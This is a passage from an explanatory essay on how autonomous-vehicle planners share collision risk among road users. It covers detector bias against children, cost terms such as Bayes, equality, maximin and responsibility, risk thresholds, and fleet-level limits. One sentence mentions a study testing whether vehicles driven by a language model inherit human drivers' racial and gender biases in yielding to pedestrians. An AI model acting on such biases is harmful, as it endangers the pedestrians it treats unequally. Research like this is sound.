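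Across all scenarios, switching from the egoistic to the collective cost raised the ego vehicle's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3%. The switch hardly slowed the car. At the T-junctions, it covered an average of 51.7 to 52.0 metres with the collective cost, compared with 52.3 metres with the egoistic one.

The altruistic cost gave the worst overall result. It put the ego vehicle at much greater risk without making other road users consistently much safer than the collective cost did. At the T-junctions, the altruistic car was closer on average to the nearest other vehicle (3.6 to 4.0 metres) than the egoistic car was (4.1 metres). A planner whose cost function leaves out the risk to its own passengers is therefore not necessarily the safest for other road users.

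These percentages are not a forecast of injuries, partly because the other road users in the simulation follow fixed paths and never react. On a real road, surprising another driver is dangerous largely because the driver may brake or swerve. Tolksdorf and colleagues also set the other road users' uncertainty by hand, with the same multiplier for everyone in a scenario, because models of what people expect a car to do are still at an early stage. They applied the change of viewpoint only partly to speed, and they expect a more suitable injury formula to show larger differences between the two sides.

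The comparison also favours the collective planner, because the study compares planners on total risk, which this planner is designed to minimise. The amount of risk traded between road users is more informative than the ranking. If a small increase in risk for one car can produce a larger reduction for each of several others, the egoistic planner forgoes a net reduction in risk, and the people who lose out aren't its customers. Whether a planner should make that trade depends on its formula for sharing risk.

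### People the detector misses

If the perception software misses a pedestrian, the planner has no predicted path, collision probability or harm value for her, so she adds nothing to the cost of any trajectory. The planner treats that piece of road as empty, and the lowest-cost path may run straight through it. Even a very large weight on pedestrian safety makes no difference, because there is no risk estimate for it to multiply.

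Researchers have repeatedly found that detectors miss children more often than adults. Brandão (2019), in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*, compared 33 detection methods on 589 labelled pedestrians. The 24 best methods all missed children more often than adults, on average 1.4 times as often, but only about 40 of the pedestrians were children. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight newer detectors on four sets of street images with 591 children and 19,524 adults. On average, the detectors missed 43.9% of the children and 23.8% of the adults. Even the detector that missed the fewest adults, 5.1%, missed 26.6% of the children.

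Li and colleagues think the main reason may be size, since a child takes up fewer pixels than an adult. They also compared the average miss rates by day and by night:

| Group | Missed by day | Missed at night |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 18.8% | 37.7% |
| Children | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| People with lighter skin | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| People with darker skin | 27.2% | 44.0% |

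Darkness makes detection worse for everyone. It also creates a small gap in detection between men and women, which was statistically significant for six of the eight detectors. The night images include only about 70 children, so the figure for children is rough. The skin-tone figures come from one of the four image sets and are not comparable with the other rows.

The evidence on skin tone is much weaker than the evidence on age. In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) found that detectors were 4 to 10% less precise for people with darker skin, and that neither time of day nor obstructed views explained the gap. But they cautioned that their main test set had only 387 people with lighter skin and 100 with darker skin, and that confirming a gap of five percentage points would take about 16,000. Li and colleagues reused the 3,513 skin-tone labels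 from the earlier study's larger training set and found no significant difference on average, though three of their detectors missed people with lighter skin significantly more often. Because the two studies used different detectors and different measures, the newer result doesn't refute the older one, but it does leave unsettled whether the 2019 gap applies to detectors in general.

Unequal treatment can also begin after detection. Studies have found racial and gender biases in which pedestrians human drivers yield to. *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026) tests for the same biases in vehicles that use a language model to decide whether to yield.

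A larger and more recent study, *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025), tested how posture affects detection by running eight detectors on images of 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. People standing with their legs together had a miss rate 6.8 percentage points higher than people whose legs were apart or bent. People seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, had a miss rate 6.3 points higher than people seen from behind and 3 points higher than people facing the car. Hiding a hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by about 21 points, which puts anyone stepping out from behind a parked car at risk. The differences in miss rate between postures hardly changed when only pedestrians who appeared large in the image were counted, so distance doesn't explain them.

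A detector gives each possible pedestrian a confidence score, and an engineer sets the minimum score at which the software reports a person. In the same study, the smaller general-purpose version of YOLOv12, a recent detector, had a miss rate of 5.9% with no minimum, 19.8% with a minimum of 0.25 and 62% with a minimum of 0.75. A lower minimum produces more false alarms and therefore more needless braking, so whoever sets it is trading passengers' comfort against pedestrians' safety.

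Researchers can hardly measure the problem for some groups. *No Pedestrian Left Behind* (2026) found that three widely used pedestrian datasets have no labels for children, elderly people or wheelchair users, and identified only one public dataset that labels all these groups. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, reports that traditional datasets lack age labels and that standard detectors still have trouble detecting children.

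If the average miss rates in Li's study applied on the road, a child's risk would enter the sum in 56% of planning cycles and an adult's in 76%. Over many cycles, a child would in effect get about three-quarters of an adult's weight. Real cars should do better. Brandão wrote that a missed pedestrian will most likely lead to a collision, but also that cars usually have lidar, which measures distance with laser light, and that their cameras capture the same person in many images as they approach. Misses in successive images are connected, because a child half hidden behind a van in one image is usually still half hidden in the next. The chance of missing a child in ten images in a row is therefore higher than the 0.03% or so it would be if each miss were independent.

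One remedy is to let the planner direct the search. The method in *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) adds hypothetical objects to the scene to find where an undetected one would change the car's plan, then checks those places more closely. In tests on three datasets, limited to moments when the car needed to brake, a quick first pass found the object that required the most braking in 70 to 90% of cases, and the extra check raised this to 92 to 97%. But the method recovered only 24 to 45% of all the pedestrians and cyclists that the first pass had missed.

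Brandão calls the choice of detector value-laden. The most accurate one in his comparison missed children and women almost twice as often as adults and men. It still found more children than the next-best detector, so switching to that one to narrow the gap would have left more children undetected. He thinks a company could reasonably choose the most accurate detector for that reason, but the decision would be harder if it found fewer children than the next-best one.

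## Formulas for sharing risk among road users

Once a planner has a collision risk for each person near the car, it needs a rule that combines these risks into one score. It could add them up or use only the highest one. These two rules can rank two paths in opposite order, so the choice of rule affects who is put in danger as much as the choice of a cost weight does.

Geisslinger and colleagues wrote such a rule into their planner. In ordinary driving, the cost of a trajectory has three parts: risk, comfort and mobility, which means getting to the destination quickly. The risk part combines four terms, each expressing an ethical principle, because they think any single principle leads to unacceptable choices in some situations. The European Commission's expert group took the same view. A 2021 version by Geisslinger and colleagues had all of the terms except the one for responsibility.

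### Average risk, unequal risk and the worst injury

The Bayes term is simply the average risk:

J_B = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_n) / n

R_i is one person's risk on the trajectory and n is the number of risks. Despite its name, the Bayes term is utilitarian, because it allows more danger for one person if that spares other people a greater amount. In his dissertation, Geisslinger gives an example of how this can go wrong. The first option gives one person a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm, 1, and leaves another person unharmed. The second gives both people a 50% chance of a harm of 0.6. The average risks are 0.25 and 0.3, so the Bayes term favours the first option, in which one person bears all the risk.

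The equality term is meant to counteract this. It is the average difference between two people's risks:

J_E = (|R_1 − R_2| + |R_1 − R_3| + |R_2 − R_3| + …) / (n(n − 1) / 2)

The numerator adds up the differences in risk between every pair of people, and the denominator is the number of pairs. The harm model already assigns a cyclist much more harm than a driver in the same collision, so evening out the risks will often mean giving the cyclist more room. But a planner that used only this term would choose certain, maximum harm to two people over a 10% chance of a harm of 0.1 to just one of them, because the term is zero when their risks are equal.

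The maximin term looks at the worst injury that anyone could suffer:

J_M = (largest H_i)^γ

H_i is the harm to person i if a collision happens, regardless of how probable the collision is. Geisslinger and colleagues trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. They included it because multiplying probability by harm can give the same value to a likely minor injury and an unlikely terrible one.

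Because the maximin term leaves out probability, it uses harms, which are often thousands of times larger than risks, and would swamp the other terms. The exponent γ, which is at least 1, shrinks it to a similar size, but shrinks small harms far more than large ones. With an exponent of 10 (an invented figure), a harm of 0.6 counts 1,024 times as much as a harm of 0.3. A setting introduced to make the terms comparable therefore also determines how much more heavily the planner weights a severe crash than a moderate one.

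In another of Geisslinger's examples, one option causes two people certain harms of 0.6 and 0.5, and the other gives each a 50% chance of the greatest possible harm. The maximin term favours the first option, while the Bayes and equality terms favour the second. On the road, the maximin term probably acts largely as a penalty on speed, since faster crashes do more harm. It was the only risk term noticeably correlated with the planner's cost for deviating from its target speed.

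### When a more equal split adds danger

The Bayes and equality terms conflict whenever the most equal path isn't the safest one overall. Suppose a car has two paths to choose from, with these risks in ten-thousandths:

| Path | Ego vehicle | Cyclist | Other car | Bayes cost | Equality cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |

If both terms have a weight of 1, path A has a cost of 4 and path B has a cost of 3, so the car takes B. The cyclist's risk falls by a quarter, but everyone else's triples, and the total risk rises from 6 to 9.

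With other weights, the cost function gives 2w_B + 2w_E for path A and 3w_B for path B, so the choice flips to A when the equality weight falls below half the Bayes weight. The maximin term makes no difference if the worst possible injury is the same on both paths. Geisslinger later took his weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them men in their twenties: 0.535 for Bayes, 0.117 for equality and 0.347 for maximin. With these weights, the car takes path A.

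It seems reasonable for path B to move some of the danger from the cyclist to the passenger in the ego vehicle, because the passenger benefits from the trip and the cyclist doesn't. But the people in the other car don't benefit either, and the equality term raises their risk just as readily as the passenger's.

The ratio of one half also determines whether a planner can favor a path that raises the safest person's risk and helps nobody. For n road users, such a path raises the average risk by 1/n of the increase and lowers the average difference by 2/n of it, so the total risk cost falls if the equality weight is more than half the Bayes weight. For example, with equal weights, a car and a cyclist with risks of 1 and 4 have a Bayes cost of 2.5 and an equality cost of 3, or 5.5 in total. If only the car's risk changes, rising to 2, the total falls to 5. Philosophers call this levelling down,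 and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake. The survey weights avoid the problem, but the equal weights that Geisslinger and colleagues used in their published evaluation do not.

A planner could instead add a cost for the highest individual risk, with probability included. That cost would also favour path B, where the highest risk is 3 instead of 4, but it would never reward a planner for needlessly endangering someone.

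### The objection that the principles conflict

Norbert Paulo and Lando Kirchmair published a comment on the planner in 2023. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, the objection is that Geisslinger and colleagues took some of the principles out of context, and that the principles can directly conflict.

The principles can conflict, as paths A and B show. Speed and safety can conflict too, and nobody thinks a planner should drop one of them for that reason. Geisslinger, who submitted his dissertation in October 2023, treats such conflicts as the reason for using several principles at once, since each alone would sometimes give a bad answer. He also says that ethical theories aim for consistency and ultimate solutions, whereas an engineer tries to improve on what exists. This is a good defence of having more than one term, but it doesn't help anyone decide which principle should give way in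 a conflict. In the planner, the weights determine that, and the 2023 paper leaves them open.

The complaint about context is stronger, at least for the maximin term. Rawls proposed his principle for the basic institutions of a society, which shape people's whole lives. Part of his argument was that people choosing those institutions without knowing their own place in society would have no basis for estimating probabilities. A motion planner applies the principle to a few seconds of traffic and has an estimate of every probability, but the maximin term does not use these estimates.

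The three principles may rarely conflict in practice. In Geisslinger's simulations, the planner would usually have chosen similar trajectories whichever principle it followed. In some scenarios, though, the chosen positions two seconds ahead were more than 10 metres apart on average.

### How averaging dilutes one person's risk

Bystanders dilute a cyclist's risk only in the Bayes term. Geisslinger's planner lists risks separately for each encounter, so every other road user adds two numbers: that person's risk from a collision with the ego vehicle, and the ego vehicle's risk from the same collision. If a cyclist is the only other road user in view, the number of listed risks, n, is 2.

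Suppose passing her would save 5 seconds and raise her risk by 0.0004, without changing the car's risk. The planner gives average risk a weight of 40,000 and each second of delay a weight of 1. Passing raises the average by 0.0002, which adds 8 to the cost, while waiting adds 5, so the car waits. Then a pedestrian comes into view on the far pavement, safely away from the car. The planner now averages over four numbers instead of two, so the same increase in her risk adds only 4, and the car passes. With ten road users in view, it adds 0.8.

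The equality term shrinks in the same way. If one person has a risk of R and everyone else has none, the average difference is 2R/n. The maximin term doesn't shrink, because it depends only on the worst possible injury.

This dilution is easy to miss in a test of how a planner shares risk. If the planner compares two paths by average risk alone, it divides both totals by the same number, so the ranking stays the same. Only the tradeoff against time and comfort changes, and it changes in the wrong direction, because a pavement full of people makes the car more likely to endanger one cyclist to save a few seconds.

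Without division, the equality term would outweigh the Bayes term in a crowd, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of people. But a designer could keep these two terms in balance by multiplying both averages by n. The Bayes term would then be a plain total, and a person in no danger would add nothing to it. The maximin term would need adjusting, because it would otherwise count for relatively less in a crowd. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner also divides its risk cost by the number of other road users, so it has the same weakness.

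### Results from 2,000 simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues tested their planner in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, which covered cities, countryside and highways in several parts of the world. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were written by hand to be dangerous. They compared their "ethical" planner with a "selfish" one that minimised only the ego vehicle's risk and a "standard" one that ignored risk. They weighted all the principles equally, as an example, not a recommendation.

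Nearly all the risks were close to zero, so Geisslinger and colleagues compared the 100 highest for each of three groups: the ego vehicle, third parties (everyone else), and the vulnerable road users among the third parties. The standard planner produced the highest risks for every group. The ethical and selfish planners exposed the ego vehicle to similar risks, but the ethical planner produced much lower risks for third parties, especially vulnerable road users. The researchers concluded that the ethical planner had moved risk from vulnerable road users to the ego vehicle, and that vulnerable road users gained more than the ego vehicle lost.

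In the simulated crashes, total harm to third parties was about the same with the ethical planner as with the selfish one. The ethical planner's main benefit therefore appeared more clearly in its own risk estimates than in the crash outcomes. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute this discrepancy to errors in the risk estimates and the small number of crashes, and both explanations are plausible.

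In his dissertation, Geisslinger reports another run of 2,000 scenarios, this time with the survey weights and separate planners for each principle. The table shows the total harm from all crashes, with each person's harm measured on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The figures for other third parties, mainly people in other vehicles, are the harm to all third parties minus the harm to vulnerable road users.

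| Planner | Ego vehicle | Vulnerable road users | Other third parties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Maximin only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| All three, survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the combined planner cut harm to vulnerable road users (pedestrians and cyclists) by more than half. Geisslinger describes this as a shift of harm to the ego vehicle, whose harm rose by 0.51. But harm to people in other vehicles, who had no say in how the car drove, rose by 1.07, about twice as much.

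The planner that used only the Bayes term did nearly as well for vulnerable road users as the combined one, and it had the lowest total harm. Most of the improvement over the selfish planner therefore seems to come from counting everyone's risk. Adding the equality and maximin terms at the survey weights reduced the harm to vulnerable road users by another 0.08 and raised the total by 0.31. A single crash could produce differences of that size, so they don't support strong conclusions. The equality term had a much clearer effect when used alone. It gave the lowest harm to vulnerable road users, but total harm was 36% higher than with the Bayes term alone. The maximin planner did almost as much harm as the one with no risk terms.

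These results don't predict how many people such planners would injure on real roads. The scenarios were so hard that the winning planners in CommonRoad's 2023 competition solved only 36% of them in one phase and 50% in the other. Other road users again followed fixed paths. Only the ego vehicle could hit a wall or the edge of the road, which inflates its share of the harm.

Wei and Wang (2023), in *Ethical Decision-making for Autonomous Driving based on LSTM Trajectory Prediction Network*, modified the planner and ran it in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios of their own. They added a new network for predicting movements and a term for the plain sum of everyone's risk, which doesn't shrink when bystanders are counted. The car completed 78% of scenarios, up from 70.7%, and total harm fell by 19%, from 22.35 to 18.16. Yet harm to vulnerable road users rose from 3.11 to 3.45. Wei and Wang suspect that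 the weight on their new term was responsible, although the new network could also have contributed. Hölzer warns that a system may reduce the total number of crashes while shifting danger from people in vehicles to people outside them.

### Whether a careless pedestrian should count for less

The fourth term lowers the cost of endangering people who are responsible for the danger they are in:

J_R = r_1 · R_1 + r_2 · R_2 + … + r_n · R_n

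Each r is a person's degree of responsibility, from 0 for none to just below 1. The whole risk cost is then:

J_risk = w_B · J_B + w_E · J_E + w_M · J_M − w_B · J_R

The preprint prints J_B instead of J_R at the end of this formula. That would cancel the Bayes term, but the text makes clear that Geisslinger and colleagues meant J_R, the responsibility cost.

A road user can acquire responsibility in three ways. The first is by breaking a traffic rule. The software computes a "reachable set", the area a person could physically and legally reach in the next few seconds. If a possible collision lies outside it, the person is responsible for that collision. The second is by being in a position that gives a driver the duty to avoid a crash, such as behind another vehicle. Third, everyone in a motor vehicle gets a small amount of responsibility, depending on the vehicle's mass, for bringing something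 dangerous onto the road. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the actual values open.

Even with the misprint corrected, the preprint's formula divides each risk by n in the Bayes term but not in the responsibility term, so together the two terms multiply a person's risk by w_B · (1/n − r). With ten risks in the calculation, this multiplier is negative for anyone whose responsibility is above 0.1, and putting that person in more danger would lower this part of the cost. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to prevent this and believed that using the same weight for both terms would do so. In his dissertation, Geisslinger warns that a negative cost would make the car deliberately try to endanger whoever was at fault, and he divides the responsibility term by n as well. The multiplier becomes w_B · (1 − r) / n, which is never negative.

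Suppose a pedestrian crosses on a red light. If the car brakes in its lane, her risk is 4 and the passenger's is 0. If it swerves, her risk is 0 and the passenger's is 3. A planner that minimizes only average risk would make the car swerve. If her responsibility is set to 0.5, her risk counts as 2, and the car stays in its lane.

There is a good argument for this. The passenger did nothing wrong, and it seems unfair to put him in danger because someone else ignored a red light. It would seem even more unfair if the swerve endangered a cyclist who had stopped at the light. Many people would accept a somewhat higher total risk to avoid that.

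But the formula applies the discount more widely than the argument justifies. Geisslinger says the aim is to take responsibility into account when one person's risk has to be traded against another's, yet the formula adds the discounted risk to the same sum as delay and comfort. With a responsibility of 0.5, the pedestrian's safety therefore also counts half as much against the passenger's time. The car would be more likely to pass close to her just to arrive sooner, and her mistake doesn't entitle the passenger to that. A designer could avoid this by applying the discount only when the alternative would put somebody else at risk.

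The software is also poorly placed to judge fault. Geisslinger and colleagues cite the philosopher Antti Kauppinen's point that a person who runs into the road may be careless or may be running for their life. They add that a vehicle that seems to be driving badly may be reacting to another one that the car's sensors can't see. Children are an even harder problem. A seven-year-old who chases a ball into the road breaks the same rule as an adult who steps out while looking at a phone, but most people would not hold the child responsible. The planner deliberately ignores age, so it would discount the risks to both equally.

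Geisslinger and colleagues also hope the term will discourage abuse, such as stepping in front of an automated car knowing it will stop. This seems unlikely to work. Pedestrians can't see the responsibility value a car assigns them, and a small discount would rarely change what the car does. To deter anyone, cars would have to be noticeably less likely to stop for people who break the rules, which would be far more dangerous than the abuse.

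Assigning responsibility by mass is easier to defend because it requires no judgement about anyone's conduct and tends to protect pedestrians. But it would discount the risk to bus passengers more than the risk to a sports car driver, because the bus is heavier.

The simulations could not settle any of this because Geisslinger and colleagues left the responsibility term out of their evaluation. They did so because the other road users never reacted to the car, which made the car always responsible for avoiding a crash.

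### Other ways to share risk

Geisslinger considered several principles that he did not adopt. A planner that makes ten decisions per second cannot ask everyone affected for consent, although people could agree in advance to the principles behind those decisions. Choosing at random would treat people equally in one sense, but would be hard to justify after a crash if the software had already identified a better path. He rejected pure selfishness and pure altruism because each depends on knowing which of the people at risk is the car's passenger. He wanted rules that people would choose without knowing whether they would be in the car or in front of it.

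In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) proposed Ethical Valence Theory, a method that allows a car to favour its passenger. The passenger and everyone around the car each have a claim not to be harmed by it, and the claim is stronger the worse the injury would be. Each person also has a "valence", which depends on how well they fit criteria chosen by the designers. These criteria could include being the car's passenger and, in principle, age or profession. However, Evans and colleagues note that a German ethics commission has ruled out distinctions based on personal features, which may leave little more than categories such as "cyclist" and "pedestrian".

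When claims conflict, the car acts on the strongest one. It does not add up the claims of different people, because Evans and colleagues follow a school of moral philosophy in which only individuals can have a complaint against a decision. If the risks stand in for claims and everyone has the same valence, this rule favours path B, because the cyclist's claim against path A has a strength of 4 and nobody's claim against path B is stronger than 3. Twenty more people coming into view would not change the result, so the method has no dilution problem.

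However, acting on the strongest claim instead of adding risks together can increase the total risk. If one path gives a single person a risk of 4 and another gives ten people a risk of 3.9 each, the car takes the second path, although its total risk is almost ten times as high. Evans and colleagues also describe the car's goal as satisfying as many claims as possible, which would favour the first path, and it isn't obvious how to reconcile the two ideas.

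Valences at least make partiality visible. A regulator could read a number that favours the passenger and object to it, but would find no such number in a planner that favours the passenger by leaving other people's injuries out of its harm model. The number could also be unlawful, because European Union rules from August 2022 forbid a fully automated vehicle from putting the lives of people inside it above the lives of those outside.

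A more basic limitation is that Evans and colleagues designed the method for unavoidable collisions. They think the car has reason to put its passenger's safety first in regular driving, which includes overtaking a cyclist.

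## Risk thresholds and what the planner does when no path meets them

A cost weight penalizes collision risk, but a large enough time saving can always outweigh the penalty. A risk threshold is the highest collision risk at which a trajectory is acceptable. The planner trades risk against delay and comfort as usual among trajectories below the threshold, but no time saving can make a trajectory above it acceptable.

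The planner that assigns a penalty of 1 per second of delay and 10,000 per collision will accept a collision probability of 0.0002 to save more than 2 seconds, and 0.006 to save more than a minute. With a limit of 0.0001 on the probability, it waits in both cases. A higher collision penalty could not enforce that limit, because a long enough delay would still outweigh it. Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014), in *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, also point out that a large penalty for failure cannot guarantee that the probability of failure stays below a given figure. Tingvall and Lie, in *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level*, describe a similar change for road traffic as a whole, in which safety stops being an economic factor in cost-benefit models and becomes a boundary condition.

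### Four levels of validity

Geisslinger and colleagues call the threshold in their planner the maximum acceptable risk. The planner sorts every candidate trajectory into one of four levels, from worst to best:

1. The vehicle cannot physically drive it.
2. It leads to a collision if everyone moves as predicted.
3. It exceeds the maximum acceptable risk.
4. It is valid.

The planner then chooses from the best level that contains at least one trajectory. If any trajectory is valid, the planner uses its usual cost function. If none is valid, it uses only the risk cost, so it doesn't penalize hard braking or lost time until it finds a valid trajectory again.

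Geisslinger describes the risk limit as a form of soft constraint. It has to be one, because a moving car must follow some path even when all of them are dangerous. The limit therefore doesn't cap the risk the car may take when no path meets it.

Switching between the two cost functions can make the car treat risk inconsistently. Suppose the limit is 10 millionths, and the car can choose between a slow path with a risk of 1 and a fast path with a risk of 9.9. Both are valid, so the car may well take the fast one. If the risks are 10.5 and 11 instead, neither path is valid and the car takes the slow one, however long the delay. So the car may accept 8.9 millionths of extra risk to save time in the first case but refuse 0.5 in the second. A designer could avoid the jump by gradually raising the weight on risk as a path nears the limit, but the rule would then be harder to explain.

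The outcome also depends on whose risk the planner compares with the limit. Geisslinger and colleagues combine the risks of separate collisions only for the ego vehicle, because the car has no information about the other dangers a third party faces. If five possible collisions each expose the passenger to a risk of 3 millionths, the combined risk is about 15 millionths, which exceeds a limit of 10 millionths. If the same trajectory exposes five pedestrians to a risk of 3 millionths each, every one of them is within the limit. This method treats individuals alike but doesn't restrict how many people the car may endanger at once.

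### What different limits did in simulation

Geisslinger tested a risk limit of one in 10 million on a simulated country road, with a slow scooter ahead and heavy oncoming traffic. Without the limit, the car overtook the scooter. With the limit and the same weights, it stayed behind, although no rule required it to keep a certain distance. The result depended on the two-second planning horizon. With a one-second horizon, the planner could not properly assess the danger of overtaking, so the car might have pulled out before the limit had any effect.

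He then tested four limits in 2,000 CommonRoad scenarios, using one planner with no risk terms in its cost function and another with the Bayes, equality and maximin terms. The table gives risks in millionths.

| Maximum acceptable risk | Average risk without risk terms | Average risk with risk terms | Total harm with risk terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 108 | 38.3 | 15.21 |
| 1,000 | 82.9 | 33.8 | 14.13 |
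| 100 | 71.3 | 26.2 | 13.32 |
| 10 | 72.5 | 24.6 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 86.3 | 24.8 | 12.73 |

A risk limit of 10 millionths cut total harm by 21% in the planner with risk terms, but left the division of harm between groups of road users largely unchanged. *Maximum Acceptable Risk as Criterion for Decision-Making in Autonomous Vehicle Trajectory Planning* (2023), an earlier paper from the same research group, also concluded from 2,000 scenarios that lower thresholds can reduce risk.

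In the dissertation, though, the average risk of the planner without risk terms rose again once the limit fell below 100. Tightening the limit from 100 to 10 reduced the share of planning steps with risks above 10 from 4% to 3%, but very high risks became more common. This is likely because the planner chose by comfort and mobility alone when it found no valid trajectory, which happened more often under a stricter limit. The planner with risk terms could fall back on minimising risk, and its average risk barely rose.

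Geisslinger attributes the extra harm at the strictest limit to the simulation, in which other road users don't brake for a slow car, so driving cautiously can cause a crash. The car's average speed rose slightly as the limit fell, from 8.68 to 8.75 metres per second. The experiment therefore can't be used to estimate how much longer trips would take on a real road under a strict limit, which people would need to know to debate the limit publicly.

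### Capping the probability of a collision

Many planners use a chance constraint, which caps the probability of a collision and ignores how bad it would be:

P(collision at any time during the plan) ≤ ε

Here ε is the highest collision probability the planner allows. This limit avoids the errors of a harm model, but it treats a bump at walking pace the same as a fatal crash.

Ono and colleagues designed a planner for small passenger aircraft that lets users set several such caps. In their example, a flight may have up to a 1% chance of failing to complete the requested trip, which includes a stop over a scenic area, but only a 0.0001% chance of entering a storm or a no-fly zone. Passengers can reasonably decide how much they mind missing the scenery, but they have a weaker claim to decide the risk of entering a no-fly zone, which may protect other people.

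The probability of a collision over a whole plan is hard to calculate, so planners often cap the probability at each time step instead. The risk over the whole plan can then exceed the cap. In *Scenario-Based Motion Planning with Bounded Probability of Collision*, De Groot, Ferranti and colleagues (2023) simulated a robot among four pedestrians, with plans of 20 steps covering four seconds. When they capped the probability at 5% per step, the riskiest plan had a 12.7% chance of a collision.

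A safe remedy is to divide the 5% among the steps, giving each 0.25%. The probability of at least one collision can never exceed the sum of the probabilities at each step, so the whole plan stays within 5%. But the sum counts much of the danger twice, which makes the robot overcautious. The riskiest plan under this rule had a collision probability of only 0.69%, about a seventh of the limit. With eight pedestrians, the 5% had to be divided among them as well, and the highest collision probability fell to 0.16%.

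De Groot and colleagues' planner draws 1,237 possible futures, each with a path for every pedestrian, and looks for a plan that avoids a collision in nearly all of them. With eight pedestrians, its riskiest plan had a collision probability of 1.28%, well under 5%, and the robot got through significantly faster than with the divided budget. If the planner finds no plan it can certify, it slows the robot down, which is sensible for a small robot among pedestrians but much less so on a motorway.

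The 5% cap limits the chance of a collision if the robot followed a whole four-second plan without replanning. At that rate it would have 45 collisions an hour, but it has far fewer because it replans 20 times a second and carries out only the start of each plan. The cap therefore doesn't measure how safe the robot is around the public. It also covers only the movements the planner predicts. In these simulations the planner knew the true probabilities of the pedestrians' movements, which no real robot does.

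A planner can also divide the risk budget unevenly. The planner in *Fast-reactive probabilistic motion planning for high-dimensional robots* (2020) starts with equal shares and checks each step against its share. *Chance Constrained Motion Planning for High-Dimensional Robots* (2018) describes a method that moves unused risk from some steps to steps that have exceeded their share. With this method, the planner finds workable plans sooner, and the plans are less cautious, but the total budget stays the same.

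On a road, however, moving risk between steps can also move it between people. Suppose a car has a collision risk budget of 10 millionths for ten steps and is beside a cyclist during only one of them. If the planner splits the budget equally, the car may expose her to a collision probability of 1 millionth. If the other nine steps are on empty road, the planner can move their shares to the step beside her and expose her to nearly 10 millionths. Both plans meet the same cap. A designer who wanted to protect individuals could set a budget for each person instead of each step.

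### Averaging the worst outcomes

Some planners limit a tail measure, which describes the worst outcomes rather than the average. Value at risk at 99.5% is the level of harm that a trajectory has at most a 0.5% chance of exceeding. Conditional value at risk is the average harm in the worst 0.5% of outcomes.

Suppose one path has a 1% chance of a harm of 0.1 and another has a 0.1% chance of a harm of 1. The measures compare them as follows:

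| Measure | Likelier, minor harm | Unlikelier, grave harm |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Value at risk, 99.5% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 0.5% | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Worst case | 0.1 | 1 |

With a limit of 0.05 on value at risk, the planner would reject the path with the minor harm and accept the one with the grave harm, because a 0.1% chance is too small to affect this measure. It does affect conditional value at risk, which ranks the path with the grave harm as worse. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) found similar reversals among simulated trajectories and concluded that no trajectory was best under every measure and limit.

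Conditional value at risk seems the better choice for protecting people from rare disasters, but only if the designer sets the tail to a small enough fraction of outcomes. Suppose the chance of a collision is one in a million on one path and two in a million on another. The worst 0.5% of outcomes then consists almost entirely of uneventful drives, and the measure equals the expected harm multiplied by 200, so it ranks the two paths exactly as expected harm would. The ranking could differ only if the tail were about as rare as the collisions themselves, and planners have the least data on outcomes that rare.

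### How a small limit adds up

A limit of 0.00001 per manoeuvre sounds strict. But if a robotaxi service makes 100,000 trips a day with 10 manoeuvres each, the limit allows up to 10 units of expected harm a day:

0.00001 × 10 × 100,000 = 10

One unit is the harm of a crash certain to cause a serious injury, so the service could seriously injure ten people a day without exceeding its limit. The real number should be far lower, because most manoeuvres carry much less risk than the limit allows. For one private car that makes two trips a day, the same limit allows one expected serious injury about every 14 years.

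A fleet ten times larger may cause ten times the harm under the same risk limit. If the extra trips replace trips by human drivers, that harm should be compared with the injuries those drivers would have caused, so the limit doesn't necessarily need tightening. But a city deciding how many robotaxis to admit also needs to know the total harm. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* outlines a proposal to choose the acceptable risk so that a whole fleet has effectively no incidents. Limiting the service in the example to one expected serious injury a year would require a per-manoeuvre limit 3,650 times lower.

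A limit per manoeuvre also doesn't protect someone the fleet meets every day. If 20 of its cars overtake the same cyclist on each of 250 working days, all at the limit, her expected harm over the year is 0.05, or about a one-in-20 chance of a serious injury. Every car has complied, because each planner counts the risk of each manoeuvre separately. An operator could reduce this problem without identifying her by adding up the estimated risks on each street and capping each street's yearly total.

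The word "manoeuvre" also needs a definition. Geisslinger's planner checks each two-second plan against its risk limit, so a six-second overtaking manoeuvre could reach that limit three times.

### Where the number could come from

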